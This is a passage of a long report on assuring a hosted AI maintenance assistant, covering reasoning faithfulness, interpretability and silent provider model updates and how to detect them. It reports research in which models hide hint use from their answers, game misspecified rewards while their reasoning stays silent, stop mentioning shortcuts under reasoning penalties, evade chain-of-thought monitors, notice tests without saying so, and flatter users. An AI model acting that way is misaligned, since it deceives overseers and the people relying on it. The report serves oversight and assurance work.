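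Models often acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. In a rougher keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning but never in the answer shown to the user. An accident investigator who had only the assistant's answers would miss this evidence, so the airline should store the reasoning where the provider makes it available.

### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

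Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of a model's calculation, so an explanation may omit a hint even when its written steps contributed to the answer. In cases where three small models failed the hint test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the reasoning had some effect there.

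They also sampled repeated explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from a small Gemma model would mention the professor was close to 90%. With metadata hints, sampling more explanations made little difference. A deployer could therefore learn about some influences by asking for several explanations, but it would not know which influences the explanations never mention.

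This supports using the written reasoning as a source of information, but it does little to support a general claim. If the reasoning contributed to the answer but left out the technician's misleading suggestion, the assessor still doesn't know what caused the error.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a stronger case for reading a model's reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and noticed that the hints, such as "the answer is A", were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR therefore created hints that needed working out, such as a sum hidden in a note about a software change. It attached them to mathematics problems that the model couldn't otherwise solve, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the hint.

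When a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, the models almost always showed the steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 such runs. An automatic detector that read the reasoning and output, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without them. To make the models rely on clues, METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt, which might have made them mention the clues more often. But prompts designed to make the models hide their reasoning did not change the results much.

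Those error rates would suit an engineer looking for faults better than an assessor trying to rule them out. Suppose the airline had an equally good detector for answers that rest on a technician's mistaken suggestion, and 10 of 10,000 answers did. The detector would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 380 sound answers. Engineers could review all 390 to find the bad ones. An assessor would need to know that the detector works on this particular fault, but a model can use a simple fact like a torque value without writing anything down.

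### How training can make reasoning less informative

Training teaches models to write out their reasoning, but it can also make that reasoning less informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In another, the prompt asked for correct programs, but the reward went to programs that failed some of their tests. Control models received rewards that matched the instructions.

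The models learned to pursue the reward while their reasoning kept discussing the instructions, even though nobody had penalised them for revealing what they were doing. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much. Another language model, which saw the question, the intended task and the reasoning, flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. A word counter would have caught every overlong answer, so checking outputs can reveal failures that an assessor would miss by reading explanations.

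These rewards were deliberately perverse, but ordinary ones can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If raters prefer fluent maintenance answers to correct ones, a model might learn to favour fluency while its reasoning mentions only hydraulics. Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy, which only someone who controls the training can use. They had a language model infer what the reward favoured from examples of rewarded and unrewarded outputs, then added its description to the training prompts. The trained models mentioned the real reward much more often, which raised two measures of how well a monitor could detect the problem by 24 and 42 percentage points.

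Penalising the reasoning directly can do more damage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

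The shortcuts had not become rarer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same amount, every 1,000 at the start, 112 of them silent, became 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in discussion. The run with the penalty was small and did not produce any released model.

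An assessor who saw only the reasoning from that run might have concluded that the model was improving. Assessors should therefore ask the provider whether any training rewarded or penalised the contents of a model's written reasoning before they rely on it. According to the Google report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Mowshowitz also notes that the released model can often evade such monitors when it has a motive, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. That fits METR's finding that written reasoning is most revealing when a model needs it to complete the task.

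Models are becoming less reliant on written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR's detection rates come from models released in 2025, so an assessor would need new measurements for a current model.

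### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain outputs from a model's internal activations instead of its text. An early hope was that each neuron, one of the small units that make up the model, would stand for one concept. Many neurons instead seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained separate networks to find learned features, directions in the space of activations that stand for a concept. Such a network approximates an activation vector *x* as

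*x* ≈ *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … + *error*

where each *dᵢ* is a feature's direction and *fᵢ* is how strongly the feature is present. Training keeps the error small and most of the strengths at zero. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it, then test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature and watching how the output changes.

Feature labels have turned out to be less reliable than they looked. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a lay overview of the field, reports that teams analysing the same model found different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to the label. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, these methods generally did no better than simpler ones.

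Circuit tracing goes further and maps how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. This explanation was plausible, but the model had used a different method. Circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

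*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Descriptions that allow a better reconstruction earn a higher reward. Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but never wrote this down. This matters to an assessor because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in service.

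However, the reward depends on reconstruction and does not directly require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Automated investigators that used the technique also did better than others at identifying a hidden flaw deliberately introduced into a model. This is good evidence that the method helps people find faults, but it does not show how many they miss.

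The most optimistic recent result concerns single neurons. In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed this up and found that neurons can be described concisely and that the descriptions help predict when they will fire. Some researchers at OpenAI called the work historic. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but denies that it will soon solve interpretability, and warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7% as though both measured the same thing.

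The 90% refers to parts of the model that have a main job. For assurance, it would be a mistake to read it as the share of the model's behaviour that anyone can explain. A technician may know what every valve in a hydraulic system does and still fail to foresee how the valves will interact in an unusual leak.

Two leading interpretability teams no longer have a complete understanding of models as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now investigates incidents and looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour. Engineers and investigators use explanations for these purposes. An airline that rents a hosted model would depend on the provider to run most interpretability tools.

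### Does an assessor need an explanation at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than explanations of opaque ones. She reasons that a separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts.

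The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors accept such treatments because careful trials show that they work. London adds that plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. He therefore wants developers to demonstrate reliable performance for a defined use, and he argues that insisting on interpretability could harm patients if it leads to less accurate decisions.

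A well-known case from the 1990s illustrates both sides' concerns. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable set of rules learned from the same data rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so sending them home based on this prediction could have killed them. Reading the rules exposed the fault, which testing on more records from the same hospitals would have missed because those records would have contained the same pattern. Validation to London's standard could also have exposed it, but only if it measured what happened to patients when doctors followed the model's advice.

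Rudin's advice works well for some questions put to the maintenance assistant. Software can look up a part number in a table and show the torque value with the relevant page, and an assessor can inspect every step. The airline has no good reason to let a language model generate the torque value. But nobody has built an interpretable model that can discuss an unusual vibration described in free text. Rudin's examples involve structured data with meaningful variables, and her claim about accuracy has little support outside such problems.

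London's approach fits the rest of the assistant's work better. The airline can test its target of fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, and 2,995 well-chosen questions without a failure would support it even if nobody could explain the answers. But a provider can change a model after testing, whereas a drug keeps the same composition after its trial. A trial also covers only the conditions it included. No practical test could support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, so an assessor would need strong evidence about the design. Bloomfield and Rushby's tenfold gain from such evidence requires 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, and no current interpretability method comes close to providing that for a large language model.

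Explanations can still improve a test by showing where to look. Suppose the assistant gives a torque of 54 newton-metres for a fitting, but the manufacturer recently changed the value to 40. The assistant explains that the fitting is steel and a standard size, which sounds sensible. An engineer edits the retrieved passage, sees that the answer doesn't change, and concludes that the model is giving the old value from memory. She then writes 300 questions about other revised values and finds 12 more errors. If 1 in 5,000 ordinary questions triggers this fault, a random test of 2,995 questions would have had a 55% chance of missing it. But reading 100 convincing explanations would not have let her rule the fault out, because the explanation for 54 was convincing too.

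## What do providers change, and what do they disclose?

The engineer found the outdated torque values in one version of the model. If the provider replaces that version next month, the errors she found may disappear and new ones may appear. The airline's 2,995 test results would then describe only the old version. The airline might not notice the change, because its software would still send questions to the same endpoint (the address and model name it uses for requests) and get fluent answers back.

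### What sits behind a model name

A hosted model is one part of a larger system, and the provider can change most of that system without changing the model's name. The examples below are invented.

| Part | A possible change | What technicians might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training on users' ratings | The assistant agrees more readily with a wrong guess |
| Numerical precision | Storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory | A few answers differ, occasionally in the torque value |
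| System prompt (standing instructions added to each request) | "Keep answers under 100 words" | A long procedure loses one of its warnings |
| Safety filters | Stricter blocking of dangerous topics | The assistant refuses a question about fire-extinguisher cartridges |
| Retrieval | A new ranking in the provider's search tool | The answer cites a different page |
| Routing | Sending short questions to a smaller model | Short questions get worse answers |
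| Serving software | A faster routine for picking the next token | An answer is occasionally garbled |

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change silent if it affects behaviour and the provider does not publicly link it to a named version and a date. They point out that governance rules mostly concern the model's weights, although many changes happen elsewhere.

Changes outside the weights can matter a lot. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three that made its programming assistant worse in March and April 2026. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed this a month later when users complained. A caching bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once, which made it forgetful. A new instruction also limited the length of its answers. Several weeks of internal testing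 had found no harm from the instruction, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Customers who called the models directly through the API avoided all three problems, but those who used Anthropic's software for building agents did not. Some of the changes were unannounced, but Anthropic had announced the lower default inside the product.

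### Aliases, snapshots and retirements

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that customers can request by name. An alias is a name that the provider may point to newer snapshots over time. When a provider retires a snapshot, requests for it fail, so every customer using it has to switch to another by the deadline.

An airline that requests a model by an alias, a name the provider can move to a newer version, agrees to changes it hasn't seen. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* explained that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended fixed versions for products in use. Abraham and Bucknall found from DeepSeek's release notes that the company kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-5's balance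 of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months under the same name.

The form of a model name does not show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. "claude-sonnet-4-6" has the same form but is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming system with that generation. Anthropic also states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. The airline should look for a commitment like this in the provider's documentation, and preferably get it into the contract.

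### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. Many users had already been complaining for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse.

The most widely reported result came from a test on prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* says that in the original version, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the test used only primes, so the right answer was always "yes". It reported a second test, on 500 numbers that were not prime, in which the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version seemed to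 be checking for divisors, so the update had apparently changed which answer the model usually guessed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with the critics' result, because the critics had left out composites with a factor below 30, and about two-thirds of composites in the tested range end in an even digit or a 5. The revised figures imply that the March version recognised roughly 70% of composites, so it probably spotted the easy ones and guessed "prime" for the others. The June version called almost everything composite. It also stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

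In a programming test, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed as delivered fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, which had started putting formatting marks around its code that the automatic judge rejected. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, compared with 52% for the earlier version. GPT-4 had become better at these problems but less useful to software that ran its output directly.

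The critics therefore distinguish a model's capabilities, which mostly come from pre-training, from its behaviour, which later training can change quickly. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but the airline has to assure behaviour. If its software looks for a number followed by "Nm" and the model starts writing "newton-metres", technicians may get a blank screen even though the model is as accurate as before.

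Many individual answers can also change even when the average score changes little. On questions from a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Randomness explains some changes of this kind, though probably not most of them. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between snapshots, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% between two runs of the same snapshot.

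The study that measured the drop in working programs compared two dated snapshots, and a customer could have requested the March snapshot by name for as long as OpenAI offered it. Some later accounts overstate how hidden this drift was. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, says the drop happened without any version change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

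The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for excessive agreeableness, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

Within days, users were widely reporting that the chatbot supported delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had agreed that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone testing GPT-4o in ChatGPT that week could have encountered three configurations under the same name: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a revised system prompt.

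OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so complaints accumulated quickly. The maintenance assistant answers only about 500 questions a day. If a similar update made it agree with a technician who wrongly suggested 54 newton-metres, he would probably be pleased with the answer and have no reason to report it.

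### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

Nobody at Anthropic meant to change how its models behaved in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run them:

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August to between 4 and 18 September, depending on the platform | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse |
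| Wrong server setting | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English answers, as did obvious errors in code |
| Compiler | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Claude Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token |

A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden the compiler fault for months. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a routine for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Customers of a hosted model can't see which compiler the provider uses, so they can't control its version the way aviation engineers do.

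Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's status page gave dates for two of the faults (*Model output quality*, 2025). The full explanation followed on 17 September.

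The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work among its servers, this rose to 16% in the worst hour. If the airline had been using the model, and 5% of the misrouted questions had got dangerous answers, the fault would have added 0.4 dangerous answers per 1,000 questions at first, which is 40% of the airline's allowance, and eight per 1,000 in the worst hour. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong server, so one technician might have got a series of bad answers while her colleagues saw nothing unusual.

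A fixed snapshot would not have protected the airline from these faults, because they were in the systems serving the model. Anthropic says that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in this incident contradicts that, but the promise does not cover accidental changes.

### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how much a customer can find out from public information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as versions, change logs, retirement and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models, and added four questions for seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, which also run other companies' models. The nine providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

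| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 (partly) |
| Lets outsiders link a response to the evaluated version | 0 |
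| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety evaluations, but a customer can't confirm that the results apply to the model answering its requests. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while customers request the dated snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07" through the API. The report does not identify which snapshot produced which results.

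Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it evaluated is the one it serves. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. But outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves the evaluated model. The model name returned with each answer doesn't prove it, because the provider writes that name.

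Independent testing could partly make up for this, but six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that might cover testing. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage of the points that applied to it, explicitly bans benchmarking. An airline should get written permission to test the assistant and to share the results with its assessor.

The same model can also behave differently depending on the host. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that is absent from OpenAI's own API. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, stated the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Another, Replicate, labels every deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes whenever they do. Customers can keep requesting old versions by their hashes. Better labelling is therefore technically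 possible, although customers still have to trust the host to run the version named on the label.

One person assigned all of these scores, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each one but did not score the providers independently. The study used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a zero means that an outsider could find no proof. The provider may still have good internal records or share more with large customers under contract. The airline should ask for such records before assuming that they don't exist.

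### When should a provider have to report a change?

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" in existing rules are too vague, and propose three triggers for a provider's duties:

- **Capability:** if a change moves benchmark scores or refusals beyond a set limit, or creates a new dangerous capability, the provider repeats its full safety evaluation.
- **Drift:** if answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set limit, the provider updates its documentation.
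- **Component:** if the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a safety filter, retrieval or routing, it records and discloses the change within a fixed period.

They present their numerical limits only as illustrations. They acknowledge that providers could keep the answers to a known set of prompts stable while behaviour changed on other prompts, so they suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret. They also propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

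The component trigger would help the airline most. It resembles the FAA's expectation that a developer will analyse what a software change affects, and it doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right benchmark. A notice that the system prompt had changed would give the airline a reason to rerun its tests.

None of the triggers would have worked perfectly in the two incidents of 2025. OpenAI had no test for agreeableness, so the GPT-4o update might have passed a capability check, though a broad drift check could have caught it. Anthropic could have disclosed its change to server routing in August, but it thought the change was routine and had not yet found the fault.

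### Why not freeze the model?

Keeping the same model for ever would avoid changes that can invalidate the airline's tests, but it would also preserve the model's weaknesses. In a test by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, a well-known trick prompt got the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to answer 78% of a set of questions it was supposed to refuse, compared with 31% for the June version. Customers who stayed on the March version would have kept its formatting and way of reasoning, but also its greater vulnerability to that trick.

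Safety improvements can make a model worse for users who liked the old behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, some users objected that its successor felt different, partly because of extra safeguards meant to detect possible health concerns and discourage people from forming relationships with the chatbot. The airline could face a similar trade-off if a safer model refused more legitimate questions about hazardous materials.

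Each revised torque value also makes a frozen model's training data more outdated, so the airline depends increasingly on the passages its software retrieves.

Providers also have practical reasons for removing old models. Anthropic retires them to free capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's email to customers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, cites reliability and a simpler choice of models. *模型棄用*, a Chinese edition of Anthropic's guidance, warns that even before they are removed, deprecated models may be less reliable than active ones.

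The best compromise for the airline is to request a fixed snapshot, test its replacement alongside it, and switch only when the replacement passes. The airline still needs a way to respond to an urgent security problem, which may mean switching the assistant off until a safer version passes.

### How long does a snapshot last?

The provider decides how long this compromise can work. As of late 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants. It may retire preview models with as little as about two weeks' notice, and it reserves the right to retire any model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

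Recent retirements suggest that a snapshot lasts a little over a year, whereas an aircraft may be in service for over 30 years. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the snapshot's date. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire the September 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its date.

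A notice period can also be shorter than a customer expects. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice for what appear to be generally available models. ChatGPT app users got less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from the app on 13 February, although the model stayed available through the API.

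Cloud hosts may set their own dates for retiring models. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API. Changing host could give the airline more time with a model, but the old test results might not apply if the new host used different filters or numerical precision.

Customers who move to a newer model can also lose the ability to set its temperature. Anthropic's latest API version rejects any request that sets the temperature, and earlier versions reject anything but the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. An airline that had tested its assistant at temperature zero could not use that setting with one of these newer models. After the old model is retired, an accident investigator can't replay a technician's question on it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but customers can't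 send requests to them.

Sixty days is barely enough time to repeat the airline's test. Marking takes 250 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work for one expert, which leaves about two weeks to write new questions, fix problems and get the result approved. If the replacement model gives even one dangerous answer, the airline will probably run out of time. It should start testing a likely replacement as soon as the provider releases one, and be ready to have technicians return to using the manual if no model passes by the deadline.

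## How can a customer check that the model is still the one assessed?

The airline knows when its test results will stop applying if the provider announces a retirement date. But if the provider updates the model without notice, the airline may keep relying on 2,995 results from a system that has been replaced.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a safety claim holds for later users only if the model's name still refers to the configuration that the assessor tested. The configuration includes the weights and everything else behind the name that could affect the behaviour in question. They call a name stable in a given context, such as a period, a region or a group of customers, if everyone who uses it there reaches the same configuration. If the name is not stable, the claim may still be true of the system the assessor tested,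 but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system now in use.

Software developers have largely solved this problem for their own code with Git, a program that records versions of source code. A model alias works like a Git branch name, which moves to newer code by design. A dated snapshot works like a tag, which is supposed to stay with one version, although a developer can move it. Hosted models rarely have anything like a commit hash, an identifier calculated from the content itself that always refers to the same content.

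### OpenAI's fingerprints

OpenAI adds a code called system_fingerprint to some API responses and says it identifies the server configuration that produced the response. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether an assessor could use it as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account every time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed.

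| Model | Name requested | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Snapshot of May 2024 | 37 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | Snapshot of November 2024 | 77 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Snapshot of August 2024 | 129 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Alias | 137 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Snapshot of April 2025 | 163 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7% |

Even the dated snapshots had dozens of fingerprints. Because the requests never changed, the variation must have come from OpenAI's side. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API leaves it out.

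A new fingerprint shows that the serving setup differed, but the model may have behaved the same. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, so it might change just because a request reached a different group of servers. If the airline had treated every new fingerprint as a new system, it would have needed 163 assessments of one dated snapshot in two months, with 40,750 hours of marking. The airline needs to measure the model's behaviour directly.

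### Comparing samples of answers

A customer can't verify the model by asking it what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer, but correctly described details such as their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. Looking for identical answers doesn't work either, because at temperature zero, hosted copies of two open models never gave exactly the same answers as copies the researchers ran themselves.

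The airline can instead save a sample of answers during the assessment and later compare it with a new sample. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this using only the text. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If the model has not changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one. The distance between the samples is

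(average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Old answers match each other in 20 positions on average, new answers match each other in 22, and old answers match new ones in 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the software runs a permutation test. It mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. It reports a change if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 12 or more.

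With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A closed model has no published weights, so the airline would have to compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

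The test is weaker when only some requests go to a different model. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed version. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, so this test would probably have missed it. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method designed for such mixtures. It looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give, after allowing for undocumented settings that also change honest hosts' outputs.

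Complete substitutions are easier to detect, and some companies that resell access to models do make them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

### Tracking the probability of one token

Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to detect changes in a model using very short requests. They send the letter "x", ask for a single token of output, and repeat this about ten times. Later they repeat the process and compare each token's average log probability between the two rounds.

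Suppose the average log-probability of one token was −0.51 (a probability of about 60%) and is now −0.60 (about 55%), while the average for another has moved from −1.20 to −1.05. The distance is the average of the two differences, 0.09 and 0.15, which is 0.12. A permutation test then checks whether this is more than the usual fluctuation. The method works because retraining or compressing a model usually changes all its weights, which slightly shifts its response even to a meaningless prompt. In experiments, the method could detect a single step of further training.

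The researchers then sampled 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open models, but each of these also seems to have changed more often. Endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, or about one every four years per endpoint. The other providers' endpoints had 34 in a combined 31.5 years, or about one a year per endpoint. A customer who rents an open model from a host therefore can't assume that it stays the same just because anyone can download the original weights.

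No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. These included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 fingerprints. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that many new fingerprints don't involve a large change in behaviour.

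Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log probabilities. A test of the first token can also miss changes that appear later in an answer, such as a setting that makes long procedures end early.

### Watching prompts with two likely answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get similar sensitivity without log probabilities. They look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that rounding differences make the answer switch between them at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

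Their method, B3IT, has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each, and keep those that produce different answers. For most services, finding one takes fewer than 1,500 requests.
2. Record 50 answers to each of five such prompts.
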